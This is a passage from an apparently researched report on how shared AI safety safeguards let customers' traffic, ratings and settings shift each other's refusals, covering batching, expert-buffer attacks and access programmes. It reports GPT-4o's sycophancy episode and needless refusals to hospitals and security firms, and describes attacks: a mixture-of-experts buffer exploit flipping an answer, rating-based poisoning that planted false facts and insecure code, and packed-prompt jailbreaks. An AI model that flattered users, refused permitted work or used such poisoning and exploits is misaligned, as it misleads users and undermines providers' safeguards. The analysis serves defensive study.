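| Type of kernel | 55 cases that had changed before | 22 changed with standard kernels, none with batch-invariant ones |

In the first study, Kadadekar gave three small models the same prompts alone and in batches of up to 32. The models always chose the highest-scoring next token, so random choice could not explain a different answer. The safety prompts included harmful instructions, jailbreaks and questions testing for social bias. For comparison, Kadadekar used capability prompts that tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Software labelled each answer, and Kadadekar counted a change of label between two conditions as a flip.

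Batching changed safety labels more often than capability labels. The difference also appeared in a smaller repeat with prompts chosen for their sensitivity, where 1.68% of safety labels and 0.42% of capability labels changed. But when Kadadekar read 63 of the changed safety cases, only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The others were scoring errors, such as cases in which the model had refused both times in different words. Correcting for these errors reduced the estimated rate of real safety changes to about 0.16%, or roughly one case in 600. Kadadekar gives no matching correction for the capability prompts, so scoring errors may account for much of the original difference.

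The study of 15 models found no general tendency for safety labels to change more often than capability labels. The safety flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the method a developer had used to align a model didn't predict its rate. How often batching changed a model's output at all was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.91. The flip rates come from automated labels without the manual correction, so the true rates are probably lower. Across these models, 159 labels flipped from compliance to refusal and 81 flipped the other way, so batching added about twice as many refusals as it removed.

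### Does it matter who shares the batch?

Kadadekar's third study comes closest to testing one customer's effect on another. It kept the batch size at eight and varied the other requests in the batch. It found no overall effect, but it would have missed one as small as the 0.16% estimated in the first study, because the smallest change it could reliably detect was 4.7 percentage points, about thirty times that size.

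Kadadekar could also confirm joint processing in only 22.1% of cases. The serving program controls when requests are combined, so two requests that arrive together may still run separately. In the worst case, all the unconfirmed requests ran separately and diluted the average, and the study could have missed an effect of up to 21 percentage points on the requests that did share a batch.

Of the 31 flips, 28 went from refusal to compliance, the unsafe direction. If each direction were equally likely and the flips were independent, the probability of 28 or more unsafe flips would be about one in 430,000. But the flips may not be independent, because Kadadekar pooled them from three kinds of batch, and a few unstable prompts could have flipped in all three. The 15-model study found the opposite tendency. Kadadekar concludes that the evidence is too weak to justify sorting requests into batches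 by their content. That seems right, since the 31 flips are only about 0.2% of the records in Kadadekar's study. A larger test with confirmed batches would still be worthwhile, because there is no reason to expect rounding alone to favor one direction.

The fourth study provides the strongest evidence about the cause. Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Kadadekar reran 55 cases from the first study, once with standard kernels and once with batch-invariant ones, on the same type of GPU. The standard kernels produced 22 flips, all on safety prompts. The batch-invariant kernels produced no flips and no changes in wording. Even with standard kernels, most of the original flips didn't recur, and only 15 of the 22 went in the same direction as before. A prompt that flips on one system may therefore be stable on another.

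All of this evidence comes from fairly small models. The three in the first and fourth studies have between 1 and 3 billion parameters, and none of the studies tested a commercial frontier model. Only Kadadekar checked the 63 cases by hand, and the kernel test covered one version of vLLM, another open-source serving program, on one type of GPU. The paired comparison could also serve as an audit method, but its results for these models can't be used to estimate a flip rate for Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

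If the 0.16% rate applied to a commercial service, a customer that sent 100,000 similar safety-test prompts a day would get about 160 changed answers. An invoice-sorting company would probably see almost none, because so few of its requests come close to a refusal. Many services also choose tokens partly at random. If a borderline prompt has a 50% chance of a refusal, the end user will see both outcomes after a few tries, and a shift to 50.1% caused by another customer's traffic would hardly matter.

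Rounding could also push a safety classifier's borderline score over its threshold. Kadadekar tested only the models' own answers, so the size of this effect on classifiers is unknown.

### The price of batch-invariant kernels

Providers could remove the rounding effect, but until recently this made their services much slower. In 2025, LMSYS introduced a deterministic mode for SGLang that was about 34% slower on average, and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

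The mode could also let one customer slow down another, for example if a bank that insists on reproducible answers shares a batch with a homework app. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of 11 requests needed a reproducible answer, but the serving program had to use the slower kernels for the whole batch. Throughput fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens a second. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why deterministic processing is largely confined to debugging and verification.

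Xin and colleagues have since reduced the slowdown from making outputs independent of the batch. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary when the serving program switches between kernels to suit the batch. Their system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and holds constant the few settings that would otherwise depend on the batch. When they tuned it for each level of load, it took 4% to 17% longer per token than standard processing. The built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as standard processing.

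Batch invariance is still off by default in vLLM. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta version that may reduce performance. Outsiders can't tell which kernels closed services use. A provider may not think even a 4% slowdown is worthwhile if the benefit is a few more consistent answers to borderline requests.

### When the content of other requests matters

In some models, the content of one request could in principle affect another. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This reduces the computation needed to run a very large model. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS as other models of this type.

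A system may limit how many tokens each expert can process and drop the excess. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed how an attacker could exploit such a limit. They used Mixtral, an open model that sends each token to at most two of eight experts. Their batch held eight prompts of 12 tokens each, 96 tokens in total, and they let each expert process only 38.

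The target prompt asked for the sum of 1 and 1, and the model's most likely answer was "2". The researchers controlled the other seven prompts and repeatedly changed them at random, keeping the changes that made the correct answer less likely. After about 60 rounds, the seven prompts filled one expert's quota, so that expert could not process a token from the target prompt. The model's most likely answer became "1".

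This was a proof of concept under conditions that favoured the attacker. Hayes and colleagues controlled everything in the batch except the target and always put the target last, where it was most vulnerable. The attack failed when the target came first or when each expert could take at least half the tokens. Mixtral doesn't limit how many tokens an expert can take by default, so the researchers had to add a limit. They tested arithmetic, but a similar attack might remove a refusal if the refusal depended on an expert that other requests had filled. Ordinary traffic could accidentally have the same effect if many similar requests arrived together.

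Several widely used models no longer seem to have this weakness, at least in standard setups. DeepSeek-V3 drops no tokens in training or in use, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* describes how DeepSeek instead spreads the model's 256 experts over 320 GPUs and uses the spare GPUs for extra copies of the busiest experts. DeepSeek recalculates this arrangement about every ten minutes from recent traffic. Customers' requests therefore affect where the copies of an expert run, but they don't stop another customer's tokens from reaching that expert.

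The batch-invariant modes provide further evidence that other requests don't push tokens away from their experts in some open models. Xin and colleagues got identical answers from a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, whatever else was in the batch. vLLM lists DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS among the models on which its own mode passed testing. Fixing the order of the sums would not be enough to keep answers identical if other requests could still displace tokens. Outsiders can't check how the providers of closed models such as Gemini 3 Pro deal with an overloaded expert.

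The problem could return, because dropping or redirecting tokens saves time. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes discarding excess tokens at busy experts to speed up answers. *BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) goes further by choosing experts for the batch as a whole, because loading an expert's weights takes time and the tokens in a batch may together need a large share of the experts. It loads a fixed number of experts, choosing those whose removal would change the batch's outputs most. If a token's top-ranked expert isn't loaded, the token is sent to the highest-ranked expert that is.

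Under this method, other customers' requests would affect an answer by design. If a batch contained 15 coding requests and one medical question, an expert that mattered only for the medical question might not be loaded. Abbasi and colleagues report that, with a generous limit on the number of experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B ran 60% faster and lost no more than 0.4 percentage points of average accuracy. Their eight tests covered skills such as maths, coding and general knowledge, but not refusals. Rare refusals could change more than average accuracy does, so a provider would need to test them separately before adopting the method. There is no public evidence that any commercial service uses it.

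Some companies pack several questions into one prompt to save money. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Batches*, found that models often answered a harmful question they would normally refuse when the same prompt also contained harmless questions. This can affect other people only if a company packs different users' questions together. Batching on a provider's hardware is different because it keeps the prompts separate, so the model doesn't read one customer's question as part of another's.

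### How ratings enter training

The effects of joint processing last for one answer, but a change learned in training stays until the provider releases a new version or restores an old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' ratings can become part of training. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model answers prompts, and several reward signals score its answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and OpenAI chooses how much weight each signal gets.

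In a hypothetical example, a model can refuse or answer a borderline request. The refusal scores 0.8 on the provider's main signal but only 0.3 on user ratings, because users rarely rate refusals highly. The answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the refusal scores higher overall, 0.75 to 0.72. At 20%, the answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.70. A modest change in the weight of user ratings can reverse which response the model learns to give, even if the individual scores stay the same.

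OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

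Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of early users seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

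This was contamination in a broad sense, because some people's ratings helped change the answers others received. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and acknowledges that a single default personality couldn't suit them all. But the ratings came from ChatGPT users, and OpenAI described the change as an update to ChatGPT, not to the service it sells to other businesses. The update combined several changes, so the effect of the ratings alone is unknown. OpenAI didn't report any change in refusals.

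### Can one person's ratings change everyone's model?

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user's ratings can change a model that is also trained on many other users' ratings, using open models of about 7 billion parameters. The simulated attacker could only write prompts and rate the answers, like any other user. The attacker asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gave a positive rating whenever it chose the false one. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback and trained the model on both.

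In the main tests, the training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 came from the attacker. One planted claim described a "wag", an animal that doesn't exist. The model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had also included the question "What is a wag?" in the prompts. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a provider that checked only overall ability could miss the attack.

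The researchers also planted false financial news, this time varying the amount of ordinary feedback. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker's ratings all push the model in one direction, while most ordinary ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

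A customer's influence on a pooled threshold depends on its share of the traffic. If the results of Hillel and colleagues also apply to commercial training, a small customer could have much more influence through ratings than through a threshold.

The effect was weaker when the model wrote its own answers. In the main tests of invented animals and financial news, it went back to its earlier answers. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were malicious, it repeated the planted content in only 16% of answers. The result also depended on the training method. With DPO, a second common method, the figures were about 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. These are far below 51% and 65%, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' effects comparable.

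Insecure code was an exception. The attacker rewarded programs that skipped a routine check of a website's identity, and the trained model then left out the check in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. The researchers think it is easier to strengthen a behavior a model already has than to teach it a new fact. Models already both refuse and comply, so ratings might shift refusals too, but Hillel and colleagues didn't test this.

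The same thing could happen without an attacker. Suppose a cookery app's end users all rate the model negatively whenever it refuses a question about sharpening knives. Their ratings would push in one direction, as the attacker's did, and the next version might answer such questions more readily for everyone. That would help other cookery apps, but it might weaken a refusal that a different customer wanted.

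Commercial providers may be better protected than these small models. They can limit how many ratings they accept from one account, remove suspicious patterns and test a new version before release. Hillel and colleagues couldn't examine such defences, but they did test whether GPT-5 would follow the instruction to choose at random. It gave the planted statement in about 43% of trials, so the first step of the attack can work on a much larger model. The experiment couldn't establish whether OpenAI's training would incorporate the result.

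### Learning from customers' requests

Providers can also train safeguards on customers' requests, without any ratings. Harmful requests are rare, so random sampling is an inefficient way to find them. In the earlier example, reviewers would have to read all 10,000 requests to find the 10 harmful ones, but they would find nine by reading only the 109 that the filter flagged. OpenAI was already choosing training examples for its moderation classifier from production traffic in 2022.

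This kind of selection gives some customers more influence than their traffic volume alone would. In the earlier example based on Kramár and colleagues' figures, a small security customer caused just over half of the false alarms. If the provider labelled every flagged request and trained on the labels, that customer would supply the same share of the harmless examples.

The effect on other customers would then depend on the labels. If reviewers correctly marked the security customer's requests as harmless, the next classifier would probably block fewer such requests, including those from other security firms. If reviewers mistook authorised penetration tests for attacks, the classifier could block more of those firms' requests because of another customer's work.

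Production data can also shape the model's own refusals, as it did in OpenAI's biology training for GPT-6 Astra. A business's contract and settings affect whether its requests can be used for training. If a customer has zero data retention, the provider has no stored conversations from that customer to train on, but the customer still uses a model that may have learned from other people's. A hospital with zero data retention might keep getting needless refusals about drug doses, and unless its staff reported them, the provider would have no record of them to help correct the next version.

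## Which safety settings do providers let each customer have?

A hospital that gets repeated needless refusals may be able to change some of the safeguards around its provider's model, though it can't retrain the model itself. Google, Microsoft and Amazon let almost any customer adjust their filters for hate speech, sexual content and similar material. Anthropic and OpenAI relax their cybersecurity and biology safeguards only for people and organisations they have vetted, and mostly for those customers' internal work.

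### Filters that any customer can adjust

Customers of the Gemini API can change its filters for each request. Google's *Safety settings* lists five adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks. In each category, Google rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. The customer can block content rated low and above, medium and above, or high only, or turn the filter off. A game studio could allow threats in its characters' dialogue and still block them in its help desk.

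In Gemini 2.5 and later models, these filters are off unless the customer turns them on. A customer that has never changed the settings therefore has no filter threshold that other customers' traffic could affect. The model's trained refusals still apply, and so do the protections Google applies to everyone. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, those protections cover severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and no customer can change them.

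The ratings measure how likely content is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher rating than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would find the second sentence worse. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the API version for its business cloud, describes a default method that also takes severity into account. A company that moved an app between the two services could therefore find different content blocked under a setting with the same name.

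On Azure, customers attach a filter configuration to a deployment, which is a copy of a model set up under their own account. A hospital could therefore run a tool for doctors and a public website with different filters. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, every customer can choose the severity (low, medium or high) at which a filter blocks. Only "managed" customers can get approval to turn a filter off, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers when it wrote the guide. Customers can switch off the separate detectors for jailbreaks and copyrighted material without approval, but in certain cases they must keep some of them on to retain Microsoft's copyright protection.

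If a crime-fiction site relaxes its violence filter, more violent text will get through, and some of it might count against the account in Microsoft's separate abuse monitoring.

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, sells access to several developers' models through Bedrock. Bedrock's Guardrails feature sorts prompts and answers into six categories of harm, with four levels of confidence from none to high, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The customer chooses the strength of each filter. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* also describes an option to report harmful content without blocking it, which customers can set separately for prompts and answers. A chemistry tutoring service could use this option to count how many of its pupils' questions a filter would block before it starts blocking any.

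### Policies that customers write themselves

Adjusting a threshold changes how much suspicious content a filter blocks, but not what the filter counts as suspicious. To change those criteria, a customer needs a classifier that follows the customer's own rules.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The customer supplies a written policy and the text to check, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. A security-training company might write that students may ask how a known attack works but not how to aim it at a named business. It could change this rule by editing a sentence, without collecting new training data. Anthropic's classifiers also start from written rules, but Anthropic writes those rules for all its customers.

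If a company runs its own copy of a safety classifier, other customers' traffic can't affect that copy. Its weights change only when the company installs a new version. However, the company has to pay for the extra computing and test whether the classifier applies the company's policy as intended.

A company's own classifier can't overrule the provider's. Suppose the provider's filter blocks 1% of a company's harmless requests, and the company's own filter independently blocks 2%. Together they block 2.98%. A business that wants a stricter policy can get it this way, but a security firm that wants fewer blocks from Anthropic or OpenAI has to ask the provider.

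### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) announces that vetted security professionals can get "reduced blocking classifiers" and access to Claude Mythos 5.1 as well as newer Opus and Sonnet models. The programme used to have a single level of access and now has three, which Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* describes as follows.

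| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 |

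Red Team Access allows penetration testing, which Anthropic normally blocks as high-risk work. Anthropic still bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. The programme doesn't change the biology safeguards, and approved users may still get some refusals for work their tier allows.

"Reduced blocking" could mean a higher threshold, a different classifier, or the same classifier with some categories switched off. Anthropic doesn't specify which. The difference matters for contamination between customers, because every revision of the shared classifier would still affect a customer who only had a higher threshold.

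In Anthropic's API console, access to reduced blocking applies to a workspace, which is a subdivision of the customer's account. A security firm can put its testers in a workspace with reduced blocking and keep its public chatbot in another with standard safeguards. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator assigns access by role, while on the smaller Team plan everyone in the organisation gets it.

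An organisation can also lose access in all its workspaces for exceeding a cap on users, even if nobody has misused the model. Every administrator counts towards the cap in the console, so a firm with 70 testers and six administrators has 76 users and is over the limit for Red Team Access. Its workspaces then lose access until it removes someone.

Applicants must prove their identity and meet security requirements. For Defense Access, these include multi-factor login and replacing API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys in this tier. Red Team Access also requires background checks and company-controlled devices. These rules address the stolen-key problem described earlier, which is more serious here because a thief would also get the relaxed safeguards.

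#### Data retention and Amazon Bedrock

The programme requires data retention so that Anthropic can look for misuse by people who now face fewer automatic blocks. But organisations that already have a retention exemption for Claude Fable or Claude Mythos models can use the programme with zero data retention. By December, Anthropic had limited this exception to internal use. Other eligible organisations will be able to use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer-held storage system described earlier, once it is ready.

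Retention also affects which customers can get reduced blocking through Bedrock. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default. Only organisations with a retention exemption can therefore use the programme there. A hospital without an exemption could not, even if it was happy to let Anthropic keep its data, but it could apply through Anthropic's own API.

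#### Serving other people

Approval covers security work on an organisation's own code, products and systems. A firm that works for clients needs a separate approval for each service. In October, Anthropic was accepting applications only for managed services, in which the firm's own staff use Claude and the client receives a finished report or corrected code.

Anthropic divides products that clients operate themselves into constrained and unconstrained ones. In a constrained product, the client can't direct the model or see its raw output. A scanner that checks code and returns a list of faults might qualify. By December, Anthropic had opened applications for constrained products, but only for defensive work and only with data retention. Unconstrained products, which include any tool whose users can write their own prompts, were still ineligible.

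The code-review company from the beginning of this report is in that last group because its users type their own questions. The user who asked about the login page would therefore be subject to the standard safeguards even if the company had approval for its internal work.

The restriction has a good reason, which is that Anthropic can't vet everyone who later signs up with a company it has vetted. If approval extended to a tool's 50,000 users and one in 10,000 were an attacker, five attackers would get reduced blocking without being vetted. But the restriction also prevents honest users, including small businesses with no security staff, from benefiting from their supplier's approval. For similar reasons, Anthropic is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

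### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that the model's safeguards might affect developers and security professionals "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers". It noted that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to attack it.

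The programme now has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive tasks such as malware analysis and checking software patches. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and advanced research, and only organisations can apply for it. OpenAI explained at the end of November that the changes each level makes depend on the model.

| Models | Without Daybreak | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
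| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

A company with only Blue approval gets special treatment on older models. If it upgrades from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol, it goes back to the same safeguards as everyone else, even though its approval hasn't changed. OpenAI may extend Blue to newer models over time. In mid-November, OpenAI reserved reduced refusals on Astra for Red customers but was working on extending them. By the end of the month, it also allowed them for Blue users in organisations that had Red.

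#### From the organisation down to the request

Approved customers still have to turn Daybreak on. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, customers who use the API need an owner of their organisation to enable it for a project other than the default one, and their software has to use a key from that project. On GPT-6.1 Terra, each request must also specify Daybreak, or the standard safeguards apply. In the Codex app, the user has to turn on a switch that is off by default.

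This arrangement lets a bank reduce refusals for its security team without changing the safeguards on its public help desk. It also creates several ways for an approved firm to get the standard safeguards by accident. If the firm suddenly sees more refusals, the cause may be a key from the wrong project rather than a change in a shared filter.

OpenAI suggests a way to test whether a customer has reduced refusals. The customer asks the model to write and document a working demonstration of a specific published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. With reduced refusals, the model may build a version that runs only on the customer's own machine. Without them, it may refuse and offer to help detect the flaw. OpenAI guarantees neither response, so a single refusal doesn't prove that the customer lacks access.

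#### Conditions of access

OpenAI verifies each business before approving access. Organisations with Red must require staff to use single sign-on, and API access to GPT-6 Cyber normally works only from approved IP addresses. Individuals who apply for Blue need a physical security key.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't make retention a general condition. A customer can have both Daybreak and zero data retention but has to request them separately. A project with zero data retention that uses GPT-6 Cyber generally also needs Private Safety Processing, the monitoring system described earlier.

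Ordinary Daybreak approval covers only internal work. Companies approved under OpenAI's separate partner programme can build its cybersecurity models into security products they sell and into client work. OpenAI also offers Daybreak through Bedrock, where Blue and Red customers use differently named models and select the setting by choosing a model.

### Access for biologists

OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers, and it offers vetted institutions a less restricted service. The approved uses include clinical and public-health work, so the hospital with the drug-dose refusals might qualify.

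OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers the company's general-purpose models, sets demanding conditions. Applicants must describe their intended research, confirm what controls they have against misuse by their own staff, and name a person to oversee access. They must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. They must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use of their access that broke the terms, which as worded could include use by someone who stole that access. Government bodies are exempt from covering these costs if the law prevents them from agreeing to do so. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety.

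A separate model, GPT-Rosalind, is for drug discovery and other advanced research. OpenAI announced it as a limited preview in April (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026) and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Anthropic also has a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

All of these programmes suit an institution with a compliance department better than a two-person company that sells biology flashcards. The flashcard company could use a different provider or a less restricted older model, but it is unlikely to get its own safety setting for biology.

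### The settings compared

| Service | What the customer can change | What stays fixed | Where the setting applies | What the customer must provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API filters | Threshold in five categories, or off | Protections against the most severe harms | Each request | No vetting |
| Azure content filters | Severity at which each filter blocks | Filters stay on without special approval | Model deployment | No vetting, except to turn filters off |
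| Bedrock Guardrails | Filter strength, and whether to block or only report | AWS's categories and ratings | Prompts and answers separately | No vetting |
| Customer's own classifier, such as gpt-oss-safeguard | The whole policy | The provider's own safeguards | Wherever the customer installs it | Computing and testing |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Reduced blocking, in three tiers | Biology safeguards and banned uses | Workspace, role or organisation | Verification, security controls and usually data retention |
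| OpenAI's Daybreak | Reduced cyber refusals on certain models | Other safeguards and some cyber refusals | Project or user, often each request | Verification and security controls |
| OpenAI's biology access | Less restricted biology help | OpenAI's power to suspend access | Organisation | Vetting, staff controls, misuse reports and usually indemnity |

Customers have the most freedom to adjust filters for offensive or upsetting content. Controls are strictest for cybersecurity and biology, which also provide this report's clearest examples of changes to everyone's safeguards. A programmer whose harmless debugging triggers Claude Fable 5's stricter classifier can't choose a lower setting. Anthropic doesn't list Fable among the models in its cyber programme, so a verified customer would have to use Mythos, Opus or Sonnet instead.

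### What a separate setting leaves in common

A simple filter blocks request x from customer i if

s(x) > τᵢ

where s is the classifier's score and τᵢ is the threshold that applies to that customer. An adjustable filter gives each customer its own τᵢ, so an invoice company's traffic can't move the hospital's threshold. But all customers still share s. If the provider retrains the classifier, s changes for everyone, including customers who have never touched their settings.

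For example, suppose a filter rates requests "medium" or higher when their raw score exceeds 2.33, and a customer blocks all such requests. If the scores of harmless requests follow a standard normal distribution, the filter blocks 1% of the customer's harmless requests. If the provider then retrains the filter's classifier on examples from other customers and all scores rise by 0.3, the same setting blocks 2.1% of them.

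The customer could respond by blocking only "high" requests, which would reduce its false-positive rate to 0.07%. But if harmful requests' scores previously followed N(3,1), the filter would then catch only 42% of those requests instead of 83%. With so few settings to choose from, the customer can't get back to its old false-positive rate of 1%.

In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a January post to Azure's support team, a customer reports that inputs the filter used to block as "high" severity now passed with a "low" rating, although nobody had changed the configuration. One example, a Korean question asking for the latest technology news, looks harmless, so the change may have corrected a mistake. The post doesn't establish whether Microsoft revised the classifier, and nothing in it suggests that another customer's traffic caused the change. If the customer's account is right,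 however, keeping the same settings didn't guarantee that the filter would keep treating inputs the same way.

Verified access separates customers further, because Anthropic and OpenAI may use a different classifier or policy for approved work. But verified customers' requests could still affect other customers, for instance by becoming training examples for the next shared classifier. Anthropic says it retains data from its cyber programme to monitor and reduce misuse, but doesn't say whether it also uses the data to retrain the classifiers it applies to other customers.

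#### How an exemption could affect everyone else

Treating one customer separately can also change the threshold for the others. In the earlier example, a security firm with 20% of harmless traffic raised the shared threshold to 3.65, because the provider wanted to flag only 1% of harmless requests overall. If the provider then gives the firm verified access and removes its traffic from the calibration sample, the threshold falls back to 2.33.

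For most customers, the false-positive rate then rises from 0.013% to 1%, while the filter catches 75% of harmful requests instead of 26%. That is probably a good tradeoff for the service as a whole. But a tiny security consultancy that hasn't applied for verification, and whose requests look like the large firm's, would lose the protection that the large firm's traffic had given it, and its false-positive rate would rise from 4.9% to 37%.

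The provider could instead keep the verified firm's requests in the sample. The threshold would then stay at 3.65, and the standard filter would continue to miss most harmful requests because the sample would include a customer that no longer uses that filter. The example is invented, but any provider that calibrates on pooled traffic and offers exemptions has to decide which customers' requests to include.

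### What providers don't disclose

Providers explain in detail how to apply for these settings and turn them on. They publish much less about how the settings relate to the shared safeguards underneath. No provider has disclosed any of the following:

- how much weight each customer has in the samples it uses to calibrate or train safeguards, or whether it limits any one customer's share;
- whether it includes traffic from verified customers when it sets thresholds for everyone else;
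- how false-positive rates differ between industries or access tiers, or how far they fall after a customer gets approval;
- which classifier scores separate ratings such as "low" and "medium", and when those boundaries move;
- what share of revisions to a shared classifier began with one customer's complaint or misuse.

Some of this secrecy has a security justification. An attacker who knew the exact score at which a filter blocks a request could more easily write prompts that score just below it. But an attacker would learn very little from a rule that no customer may supply more than, say, 5% of a calibration sample. An attacker would also learn very little from a false-positive rate for hospitals or law firms, provided that each group is large enough to hide individual customers.

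## Would separate thresholds for each customer work better?

If a provider calculated each customer's threshold from that customer's traffic alone, no customer could change another's threshold. The access programmes in the previous section already separate a few vetted customers. Extending this to everyone would be difficult because most customers send too few requests to set a threshold reliably. How strictly the provider checks a customer would also depend on that customer's own requests, which an attacker could exploit.

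### How much data a threshold needs

Suppose a filter has flagged none of a customer's first 3,000 harmless requests. Its false-positive rate for that customer may still be above zero. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no flags would be

(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 5%

so the provider can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests, which means that 300 requests without a flag support a limit of 1%. A customer that sends 100 harmless requests a week would need about seven months to reach 3,000, and someone would have to check that the requests really were harmless.

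A threshold set on a small sample is similarly uncertain. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, set one from 192 legitimate replies, allowing at most three false alarms (1.6%). For new replies from the same source, the true rate of false alarms under such a rule has a 90% chance of being between about 0.7% and 4%. Two customers with identical traffic could therefore end up with quite different filters by chance.

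The provider needs more data from each customer to be sure about many customers at once. To be 95% sure that none of 1,000 customers has a false-positive rate above 1%, it needs nearly 1,000 requests without a flag from each, compared with 300 if it were checking only one customer.

Missed attacks are even harder to measure. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, a customer who sends 10,000 requests will send about ten harmful ones. The provider would first have to find those ten, and they would be too few to reliably distinguish a filter that catches 90% of attacks from one that catches 70%. A provider with separate thresholds would therefore probably still have to test detection on a shared collection of attacks.

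### Partial pooling

A compromise is to start from what is typical of all customers and move towards a customer's own record as its data accumulates. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In the simplest version, the provider treats its general experience as if it were extra data. If the typical record is 10 false alarms in 5,000 harmless requests, a customer with x false alarms in n harmless requests gets the estimate

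(10 + x) / (5,000 + n)

The table applies this to three customers with the same raw rate of 2%. The last column uses a weaker starting point with the same average, 1 false alarm in 500 requests.

| Customer's record | Raw rate | Estimate, starting from 10 in 5,000 | Estimate, starting from 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in 400 | 2% | 0.33% | 1.00% |
| 100 in 5,000 | 2% | 1.10% | 1.84% |
| 20,000 in 1,000,000 | 2% | 1.99% | 2.00% |

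The estimate for the customer with a million requests depends almost entirely on its own record. For the customer with 400, general experience counts more than twelve times as much as its own data, so the estimate stays close to the typical 0.2%. This keeps the provider from overreacting to a few flags that occurred by chance.

It can also hide a real problem. If the small customer's true rate were 0.2%, eight or more false alarms in 400 requests would happen only about twice in a million times. A higher true rate is a far more likely explanation than chance, so an estimate of 0.33% is probably much too low. Starting from 10 in 5,000 assumes that nearly all customers have rates between about 0.1% and 0.3%. The Gemini probe's results on coding and security prompts suggest that real customers may differ much more. A provider could give the starting point less weight or use a different one for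 each industry.

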